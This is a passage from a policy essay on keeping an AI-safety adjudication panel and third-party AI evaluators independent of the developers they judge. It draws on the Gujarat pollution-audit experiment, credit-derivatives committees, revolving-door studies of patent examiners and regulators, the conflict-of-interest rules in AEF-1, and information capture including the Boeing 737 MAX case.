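Settlements would also distort an AI panel's record. If developers quietly fixed their clearest breaches to get complaints dropped, the panel would hear mostly doubtful cases and could acquit in nearly all of them without bias. Publishing the terms of every settlement would make the panel's acquittal rate easier to interpret.

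### The Gujarat experiment

A rare experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat took the power to hire and pay auditors away from the companies they audited. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times to measure air and water pollution. Before the experiment, plants chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve a plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 per audit, less than it usually cost to take the required samples, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings.

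*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to test a different system. The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and a random half got the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

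The researchers also commissioned repeat readings at some plants under the old system, which showed that its audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but only 41% did in the repeat readings. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a report would look plausible and draw little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

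The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by discharging cleaner water. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest AI evaluators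 might likewise have little effect on developers if the panel seldom acted on their findings.

The experiment cannot show for certain which part of the new system improved reporting, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, but another change at that time could have contributed. The evidence for the repeat readings is weaker. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent check of their work there. Higher income does not by itself explain the improvement, since firms working under both systems had the same extra money whichever plant they were visiting.

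The results do not isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money, and an auditor whom plants still choose can benefit from a reputation for leniency despite some checks. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund would therefore be relying on something the experiment did not test. It would also need a second team able to repeat some of the evaluators' tests, and a way to stop the two teams colluding, which Duflo and colleagues warn could happen over a longer period.

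### Judges with money riding on the outcome

Financial markets have an adjudicator whose members may gain or lose by its decisions. A credit default swap works much like insurance against a borrower failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays regular fees, and the seller pays out if there is a default or a similar "credit event". It can be unclear whether one has happened, for instance when a government intervenes in a failing bank. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees decide such questions for the whole market. Each committee has up to ten voting dealers, such as large banks, and up to five voting investors, such as fund managers. Any of these firms may have bought or sold swaps on the borrower in question.

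Twelve of the fifteen members must agree before a committee can declare a credit event. If they can't reach that threshold, the question goes to outside reviewers. ISDA (2012), the derivatives industry's trade association, described the threshold as a safeguard against both buyers and sellers of protection. *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults* points out that every swap has a buyer and a seller, so there will almost always be members arguing each side. Members can't recuse themselves, and the committees publish their votes. Since 2016, the people who vote on each firm's behalf have had to be independent of certain parts of its business, including credit trading and lending.

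The external review is a working part of the system. The committee could not reach 80% agreement on whether the government's intervention in Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, had triggered a credit event, so the question was due to go to independent reviewers, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*.

Some traders have claimed that members vote according to their trading positions rather than the legal merits. GlobalCapital's *ISDA Rejects Claims Of Voter Irregularity* reported that ISDA rejected the claim. An independent review that ISDA (2024) commissioned does not resolve the dispute, because ISDA asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision. The consultation that followed covered governance, transparency and independence, and respondents supported most of the proposed changes, according to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of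 The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) describes a reform under which a separate governance committee now sets the rules and cannot take part in decisions. It must also give the market at least 30 days to comment on a proposed change. This makes it harder for members to rewrite a rule to win a particular case.

An AI panel could copy the high threshold, but only if it also copied the external review. With five judges and an ordinary majority, a developer needs three votes for an acquittal. If either verdict required four votes, and outside reviewers decided cases where neither verdict got four, the developer would need four votes for the panel to acquit it. But if the panel acquitted whenever there were fewer than four votes for a breach, the developer would need only two. The developer could still try to influence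 the outside reviewers, so it should have no say in choosing them.

Copying the membership would be riskier. In the swaps market, the buyers and sellers of protection have opposite interests in each decision. Rival developers on an AI panel would share an interest in lenient precedents, even if some wanted to hurt a competitor. No group would naturally gain $1 billion from a breach finding.

### Who should pay AI evaluators

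AI evaluators get their money from donors, developers or both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. Several contributors work for AI evaluators and might benefit from wider auditing, but the warning fits what happened in Gujarat. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness because it calls for each company to bring in its own auditor.

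Donors usually have no bond at stake, so funding from them avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator that must renew its grants every year has a reason to please its donors, who may prefer alarming findings or, if they have invested in AI companies, reassuring ones. Long grants from donors with different interests would reduce this pressure. The developer would still control access to future models, which Brundage and colleagues think may put evaluators under implicit pressure to soften their conclusions.

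Insurers are another possible source of money. They have a strong incentive to measure risk accurately, since they lose money if they charge a dangerous customer too little. This incentive works best before an insurer sets its price. Once it has agreed to cover the harm a model does, it might not want a breach finding that helps victims claim compensation. An insurer that had agreed to cover a forfeited bond could lose $1 billion if the adjudicator found a breach. It would therefore make more sense for insurers to pay for routine audits than for investigations of alleged breaches.

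Brundage and colleagues also suggest that business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether the model it uses is safe, but may not want a verdict that forces the developer to withdraw it.

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central fund would be an industry-wide levy or a pool of money run by a regulator. A public body would choose the evaluator, and every developer would pay an amount fixed in advance, whatever the evaluator found. A levy of $20 million a year on each of five developers would raise $100 million, at a tiny cost to a leading developer. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, at £66 million.

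Random assignment would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, in a handful of organisations that often specialise. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one evaluator could run a given test, the developer would know in advance whom it had to please.

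A regulator could begin by paying to train more evaluators in the most important tests. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation from evaluators that do poor work. If this body reran some of the tests as well as reading the reports, it would serve a similar purpose to the repeat readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way of paying evaluators, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Until there is more, a levy combined with independent assignment and repeat tests has the most experimental support, though that support comes from factories.

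### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. In FINRA's arbitration system, outside accountants confirmed that the lists of arbitrators were random, but customers still received less because the rules let well-informed firms strike names from the lists. The staff of an AI standards body could likewise follow its procedures honestly and still produce verdicts that favoured developers.

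The Council on Foreign Relations article on the proposal compares industry funding with credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's main protection is that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board. But the article reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a professor with no ties to AI might join the board and later advise an AI investor. Governors should therefore have to declare their interests every year and leave if a serious conflict develops.

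The article recommends that no money from AI companies influence how the body defines "safe" and "tested". Companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not meet this condition if its three founding companies paid for all its work, including writing any rules on how to carry out safety commitments.

Voluntary funding also gives members something like the power to reappoint the whole body. If the three founders paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. The staff would know this before every verdict, even if nobody mentioned it. A levy set by law would solve this. Without one, each developer could deposit ten years of dues when it posted its bond, and lose both the deposit and the bond if it left early.

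Even if judges were drawn at random, someone would have to decide who was in the pool. If developers chose the candidates, the panels would tend to share the pool's leaning. A public body could appoint a pool much larger than the panel, using nominations from developers, safety researchers and consumer groups, and then select five judges by lot for each case. Each judge could serve a single term of, say, eight years, on a fixed salary regardless of how many cases they heard. Judges would then have no reappointment to seek, although many would still need another job afterwards.

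## Jobs that pass between developers and their judges

A judge whose term on the panel is ending may hope to work next for one of the developers the panel oversees, since few other employers will pay as much for detailed knowledge of frontier AI. The panel may also recruit people who used to work for developers. Scholars call this movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that judge it the revolving door.

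Suppose a job at a developer is worth $3 million more to a panel member than her panel post, and she has a 20% chance of getting it. If voting to find a breach would cut that chance to 10%, the vote costs her 10% of $3 million, or $300,000, on average. She can face this incentive without anyone offering her a job, as long as she notices whom the developer hires.

A job is a much cheaper favour for the developer than a bribe. Hiding a bribe may use up most of its value, but hiring a former judge is usually legal, and the company gets an employee for its money. If it would have paid someone equally good the same salary, the favour costs it nothing.

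### Three explanations

Officials who leave for private-sector jobs may have gone easy on companies in return for a job, or in the hope of one. They may instead have been tough to show off their skill. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator may want to hire the lawyer who kept beating it, and in that case the prospect of a better job improves enforcement. Or companies may hire officials for what they know, such as how to comply with a complicated rule, without the prospect of a job having affected their decisions.

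These hypotheses make different predictions:

| | Decisions about the future employer | Decisions about other companies | When officials leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leniency for a job** | Softer | Softer only towards other likely employers | When companies are hiring, with most leniency just before |
| **Toughness to display skill** | No softer than usual | Harsher or more accurate | After building a strong record |
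| **Movement of expertise** | No change | No change | When rules become stricter or more complicated |

Counting the people who change jobs cannot distinguish among the three hypotheses. For example, all three are compatible with a finding, cited in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed 789 notices in five years saying they intended to represent companies before the agency.

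The timing of hires is more informative. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after an agency's rules became one standard deviation more restrictive for them. This fits the expertise hypothesis, since stricter rules make knowledge of the rules more valuable. But stricter rules also make influence more valuable, so the result does not rule out leniency. Researchers would need to look at individual decisions to do that.

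### Patent examiners and their future employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, did this for the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many leave within a few years for law firms that prepare inventors' applications and argue with examiners about them. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000.

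The economists linked just over a million applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the examiners who handled them. They then used the official register of patent practitioners to see which firms had hired those examiners. Their model of an examiner's decision is

y = θx + η + ε.

In this equation, y is the protection the examiner gives a firm's application, and x is how much she wants to work for the firm. The other two terms, η (eta) and ε (epsilon), make up the protection she thinks the application deserves. Capture means that θ (theta) is greater than zero, so wanting the job leads her to treat the firm better. But η may also rise with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of its applications and also want to join it, without favouring it.

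To reduce this problem, Tabakovic and Wollmann controlled for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall. Examiners were still about 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the applicant's law firm later hired them. Without the controls, the gap was 11.9 points. The average grant rate was 63%.

Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but did not. They granted about 5 percentage points more patents to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, even when the economists excluded decisions about the employer itself. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, the economists describe this as somewhat stronger evidence of capture, because a fondness for one firm would not explain leniency towards its neighbours.

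Examiners also favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Those who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were also more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. All the examiners had chosen their universities before joining the office, so a good impression of a firm's applications could not have caused the connection.

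The office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so the pattern is unlikely to come from examiners choosing easy applications from firms they liked. It also doesn't seem to come from examiners recognising good inventions that their colleagues missed, because the patents they granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations in other patents.

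Tabakovic and Wollmann do not infer that anyone struck a deal, because an unspoken understanding, or a social norm against being hard on a possible employer, would produce the same figures. They also found that examiners who later joined law firms had a grant rate about 4.5 percentage points higher for applicants in general. They are reluctant to call this capture, since such examiners may simply be more generous, but the result is the opposite of what the toughness hypothesis predicts.

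### Lawyers, bank supervisors and credit analysts

The best evidence that regulators who later move to industry can be tougher comes from the SEC. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been more aggressive than their colleagues, but the results for those based in Washington looked more like leniency.

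This study measures how tough the lawyers were in general. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that its result is not specific to particular defendants. A lawyer who was tough in most cases could still have been lenient in the one that mattered to her next employer.

The incentive to be tough may also be weaker for a judge than for a trial lawyer. A defence firm can sell a former prosecutor's courtroom skill to its clients. An AI developer might want a former judge who had written a rigorous breach finding, because she would know how to avoid another, but it might also prefer someone less likely to embarrass it. Judges can also be too tough. If law firms or rival developers hired judges who had made famous breach findings, panel members would have a reason to declare breaches that had not happened.

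David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a much larger group in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the published CVs of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector during booms, and also when enforcement was intense. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, we would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was weak. They conclude that the pattern better fits "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn the rules at the agency and then sell that knowledge. However, comparing states and periods cannot show whether a particular supervisor went easy on a particular bank, because one lenient supervisor would hardly affect a state's total.

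Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and some later go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, so that a high rating for a sound company would not be mistaken for generosity. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary. The study found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

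In *The Job Rating Game*, first circulated in 2015, Elisabeth Kempf found a similar bias among another group of analysts, but also found that the analysts whom banks hired were more accurate overall. So the hypotheses are compatible. The prospect of a good job may make someone better at most of her work but worse at judging her next employer. Her average accuracy would then be a poor guide to how she would judge that employer.

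### How closely a patent examiner resembles a panel judge

Patent examiners are the closest match because they decide separate cases that others assign to them, and each decision favours or disappoints an identifiable firm. The examiner's name is on the cover sheet of every decision, so the firm knows who decided its case. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a formality. SEC lawyers build cases over years and bank supervisors monitor institutions continuously, so it is harder to say what one official would have decided differently.

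A bias as large as the patent office's would make the panel much less likely to find a breach. Suppose each of the five judges has a 60% chance of voting for a breach, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is about 68%. If hopes of a job lowered each judge's chance by 8.5 percentage points, the chance of a breach finding would fall to about 53%. With $18.5 billion at stake, the developer would gain about $2.9 billion on average without paying anyone.

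But there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for panel judges. The examiners were mostly near the start of their careers and made many decisions that few outsiders would read. A panel judge would probably be senior, and journalists would study her vote in a billion-dollar case. Her reputation could suffer badly if she acquitted a developer on weak grounds and then joined it.

Examiners also have more room to be slightly generous. An applicant can usually get some kind of patent by narrowing its claims, so the examiner mainly decides how much narrowing to require. A judge has to vote yes or no, so a small temptation may matter only when the case is close. But the examiners' future employers were law firms that represented the inventors. Like the credit analysts, a judge who joined a developer would be working for the company she had judged, and she would earn much more than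 a patent attorney does.

### Inspection plans that reached KPMG

People who change jobs can also take secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American audit firms by checking some of their audits. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential documents with him and told his new colleagues which audits the board planned to inspect. A second PCAOB employee joined the firm later that year.

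The leak continued because the second recruit had a friend still at the PCAOB. The friend, who was looking for a job at KPMG himself, passed on lists of planned inspections in 2016 and 2017. Partners used the 2016 list to review audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner reported it in early 2017. Two years later KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered staff cheating on internal training exams.

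The PCAOB's inspectors could have marked every audit honestly and still have been misled about the firm's usual standards. An AI developer that knew an evaluator's test questions would gain in the same way, since it could train a model to handle those questions without making the model safer.

A ban on taking jobs at KPMG would have blocked the route by which the first secrets reached the firm, and might have removed the last official's motive. It would not have stopped an official who wanted money or was doing a friend a favour. An AI evaluator should therefore also change its unused tests whenever someone who knows them leaves to join a developer, and record who opens the test plans.

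### Job ties among AI evaluators

Staff already move between frontier developers and the organisations that test their models. Curi reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Former OpenAI staff founded Averi, an institute that aims to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Bak-Coleman notes that the chief executive of Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

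*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples from particular evaluations. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Another had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety account of the model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o by Transluce, a non-profit research organisation.

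Past employment is weak evidence of leniency. The three hypotheses mostly concern an official's next job, and someone who has left a company may not want to return. Some people leave because they disagree with their employer. Former staff may still share their old colleagues' outlook, and they may own shares, although these matter less than the prospect of a job. If a breach finding took 1% off a developer's value, a judge with $2 million of its shares would lose $20,000, compared with the $300,000 that a reduced chance of a job cost in the earlier example. She can also sell her shares before the case, which she cannot do with the prospect of a job.

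Bak-Coleman's most serious example is an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR published it on 5 November 2026, before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when bad news could have been expensive for the company.

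In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Like METR's critical review in May, this is some evidence against capture, though it cannot show what one member of the team did or whether METR would have been harsher without that person.

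Bak-Coleman nevertheless writes of "clearly captured evaluations". The examples again show possible motives rather than a corrupted finding, but they also show that a conflict of interest can get past the rules meant to catch it.

### What AEF-1 asks about jobs

The rules are in AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as a test of whether a specific evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods.

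Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. The checklist includes items on equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and on whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors.

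Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the developer last month, just finished a consulting contract with it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. METR's assessment of Anthropic could therefore record a "No" despite the job talks. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for those talks, so METR did not hide them. The general duty to disclose conflicts may have led METR to report the talks even though the specific question did not cover them, but a less careful evaluator could assume that answering the checklist was enough.

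A similar problem arises when a developer's competitor has a stake in its evaluator. AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose that stake, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, which are outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if it still holds that stake, it has a financial tie to a firm that is judging its competitor.

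The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter in some respects. It says developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. It also calls on evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but none of its specific minimum rules mentions past or future jobs.

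Older professions have wording that would close most of the gap. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations go further when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI panel could ask each member about jobs, consulting and discussions about jobs over the past four years, and bar anyone with a recent tie to the accused developer or its rivals from voting.

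Disclosure alone is enough for a tie that is old or small, but not for a pending job offer, because readers who know about the offer still cannot tell how it affected the verdict. US federal law bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The same rule would disrupt the panel's work very little, since a judge who wanted the job could give up the case.

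### Cooling-off periods and the small pool of experts

A cooling-off period bars people from certain jobs for some time after they leave a post. Suppose the $3 million job pays an extra $500,000 a year for six years, and a ban makes the panel member miss the first two. The job is then worth $2 million more than her panel post. If a breach finding still cuts her chance of getting it from 20% to 10%, her expected loss is $200,000 instead of $300,000. A ban may also weaken the link between the verdict and the job, because the developer's managers and needs will have changed by the time she can join. If a breach finding then lowered her chance by only 5 percentage points, her expected loss would be $100,000.

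Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to argue for such bans. People who can never use their expertise in a well-paid private job may not join the agency. The revolving door might also make examiners work much harder, even if it biases some of their decisions, and the patent study could not compare the two effects. Kempf's evidence of more accurate analysts suggests that this worry is justified.

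The worry that employment restrictions would leave too few qualified candidates is especially serious in AI. Companies and safety officials defend the existing ties by saying that the research community has always been small, and Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred full-time safety evaluators supports them. Suppose 300 people are qualified to investigate a frontier developer and one in ten would accept a post, which gives 30 candidates. If 200 of the 300 had worked for a developer in the past four years, a four-year rule on previous employment would leave ten. A long ban on later employment might then deter half of those.

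The reply best supports hiring developers' former staff to run tests, because they know where a company keeps its records and which results look suspicious. It gives much less support to letting someone test a company while discussing a job there, because excluding that person would remove them from only one case. It is also weaker for judges than for investigators, because judges must understand expert evidence but don't need to be able to produce it. Retired judges, accident investigators and engineers from aviation or nuclear power could fill some of the five seats, and many of them would have no prospect of a job in AI.

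The panel could therefore set different rules for different posts. Investigators might be banned for one year from joining any developer they had investigated, and be required to leave a case as soon as job talks begin. Judges could be banned for perhaps four years from joining any developer that has posted a bond. Their ban should also cover those developers' main law firms, since patent examiners favoured the law firms that might hire them.

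The panel could pay former judges to keep to this restriction. Paying each of five judges $500,000 a year for four years after her term would total $10 million, a hundredth of the size of a single bond. A judge would lose the money if she joined a forbidden employer. The payments should not depend on how the judges had voted.

It would also make sense to put the ban in the bond agreement, so that a developer that hired a judge too early would owe a penalty of its own. A former judge with a family to support would find it hard to refuse $3 million, and suing her would look harsh. The developer can comply more easily, by hiring someone else.

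## Dependence on the developer for evidence

Even a judge whose pay and career prospects don't depend on developers needs evidence to find a breach, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Scholars call a body's reliance on the party it judges for evidence and expertise information dependence. This reliance is often unavoidable, but it becomes a channel of capture when the developer exploits it to influence the verdict.

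A developer could withhold a test record that proves it broke a safety commitment. It could also bury the record among so many other documents that the panel judging the case doesn't find it in time. Or it could hand the record over but be the only party that understands it. The power to demand documents helps against withholding, but it can also leave the panel with more documents to search, and it doesn't help a panel that can't interpret what it receives.

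### When silence counts against the developer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that a company may gain nothing by withholding evidence, even when nobody can force it to disclose that evidence. Their argument applies to evidence that a company can hide but cannot forge.

Suppose five developers each hold a genuine record of how dangerous their model is, with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where a lower score is safer. If all five stayed silent, the panel would assume that each had the average score, 30. The developers with 10 and 20 would do better to publish. The panel would then know that the silent developers averaged 40, so the one with 30 would publish too. That would raise the average to 45, so the developer with 40 would also publish. Only the developer with 50 would still be silent, and the panel could infer its score. Economists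 call this unravelling.

A panel can infer bad news from a developer's silence only if it knows that every developer has a record. Ronald Dye dropped the equivalent assumption about company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

The same problem would limit what the panel could infer from silence. Suppose it starts with a 30% estimate that the accused developer broke its commitment. Let h be the share of compliant developers that would hold a record clearing them, and suppose that they would always produce it. A developer in breach has no such record. After silence, the chance of a breach is

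0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h)].

In a group of 100 accused developers, 30 are in breach and all 30 stay silent. If h, the share of compliant developers that do not stay silent, is 80%, then 14 of the 70 compliant developers are silent too, and a silent developer has a 30 in 44 chance of being in breach, or 68%. If h is 30%, then 49 compliant developers are silent and the chance is 30 in 79, or 38%. That is not much higher than the 30% chance for any accused developer, so the panel learns very little from the silence.

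An adverse inference is a rule that lets a judge treat missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that should have supplied it. The calculation shows that such a rule is only as reliable as the developer's record-keeping. If the bond agreement required every developer to log its safety tests and deposit dated copies with an outside custodian, h would rise and a failure to produce evidence would become suspicious. Without that duty, the rule would mostly punish companies with poor records, and a developer that feared the result of a test would have a reason not to run it.

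Even with good records, silence alone is a poor basis for taking $1 billion. When h is 80%, almost a third of breach findings based on silence would be false. To make a breach 95% likely, h would have to be about 98%. The panel could instead combine silence with other evidence. If the former employee's testimony is twice as likely when there was a breach as when there was not, it raises the probability of a breach from 68% to 81%, but from 38% to only 55%. Failing to keep a required record could also carry a separate, smaller penalty, which the panel could impose without deciding what the record would have shown.

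### A million documents

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the opposite tactic in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). By "information capture" she meant gaining control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information and the effort needed to process it. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, because a court may strike the rule down if they ignored an important one. But nothing limits how much a company can send. Companies therefore have reason to submit long technical comments, while opponents with small staffs struggle to keep up and may drop out. The agency ends up hearing mainly from one side, even though nobody has withheld information.

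Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters followed this up in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments, and public-interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. This fits Wagner's account but does not prove that the volume of material drove the groups away, since they might have lacked the money to take part even if every submission had been short.

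An investigation is easier to overwhelm with documents than a rulemaking, because its outcome may depend on just a few of them. Suppose a developer hands over a million documents, five of which would prove a breach. Ten investigators who each read 500 documents a day would need 200 working days to read them all. If they had time to read only 5% of the documents, chosen at random, they would have a 77% chance of missing all five.

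A larger staff would help the panel, but making the developer sort the documents would be cheaper, since it knows where everything is. The panel could require an index and a short signed statement identifying every document that bears on the alleged breach. The developer would face a heavy penalty for omitting a decisive document from the statement, even if it had handed that document over with the rest. The panel would also have to ask narrower questions, because an investigator who demands every message about a model is partly responsible for the excess of documents.

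### Evidence that only the developer understands

The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled this dependence in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), a chapter in the book that Carpenter and Moss edited. In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm that knows more than the agency about what each policy would do. The agency can try to build its own expertise, but in a complex field this is expensive and less effective. As complexity rises, the agency relies more on the firm, and policy moves towards what the firm wants. The agency could avoid this bias by ignoring the firm, but its policies would then be badly informed. A legislature that foresees this problem may choose not to regulate at all.

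A much simpler calculation shows how the same pressure could affect an honest panel. Suppose 30% of accused developers are in breach, and a developer's experts always argue that there was no breach. The panel's own experts misread the evidence with probability e, whether or not there was a breach. The panel gets a share e of its cases wrong if it follows its experts, and 30% wrong if it always accepts the developer's account. Once e passes 30%, the panel makes fewer mistakes by acquitting everyone.

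That conclusion treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a false acquittal does twice as much harm as a false breach finding, the panel should follow its own experts until e reaches about 46%. The panel could also consult several teams of experts and follow the majority. If three teams were each wrong 35% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong 28% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if all three had learned their methods from the same developers and made the same mistakes.

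McCarty was writing mainly about finance, and some of his assumptions fit AI better than others. His assumption that independent expertise is expensive fits well, because the panel would be competing with developers for a few hundred specialists. But his model has only one regulated firm, whereas the accused developer has rivals whose engineers could explain its test results. The rivals have their own reasons to mislead the panel, although the panel could at least compare their account with the developer's. A developer may also understand less than the firm in McCarty's model does, since AI companies often cannot explain why their systems behaved as they did.

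McCarty's agency is also choosing a policy and has to predict its effects, while the panel only has to establish what happened. The wording of the commitment can make that much easier. An outsider can check a promise to hold back any model that scores above 60 on a named test, but may need the developer's help to decide whether a model gives novices "significant help". The drawback of the simpler promise is that a developer could keep it even as the test became a worse measure of the danger.

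### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, a safety agency left much of the fact-finding to the company it was judging. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it lets employees of large manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff supervised around 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

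The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

Boeing had withheld important evidence from the FAA. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, although official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

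The FAA received other facts in pieces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of aviation experts, found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete system. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the documents did not reflect the change. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists would probably have looked more closely if they had understood the whole design. Scattering the facts across separate documents was enough to obscure the design, even without an overwhelming volume of paperwork.

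The delegated employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but their pay and prospects depended on Boeing, which put even honest employees in a difficult position. According to the House committee, about four in ten said in a 2016 internal Boeing survey that they had perceived undue pressure.

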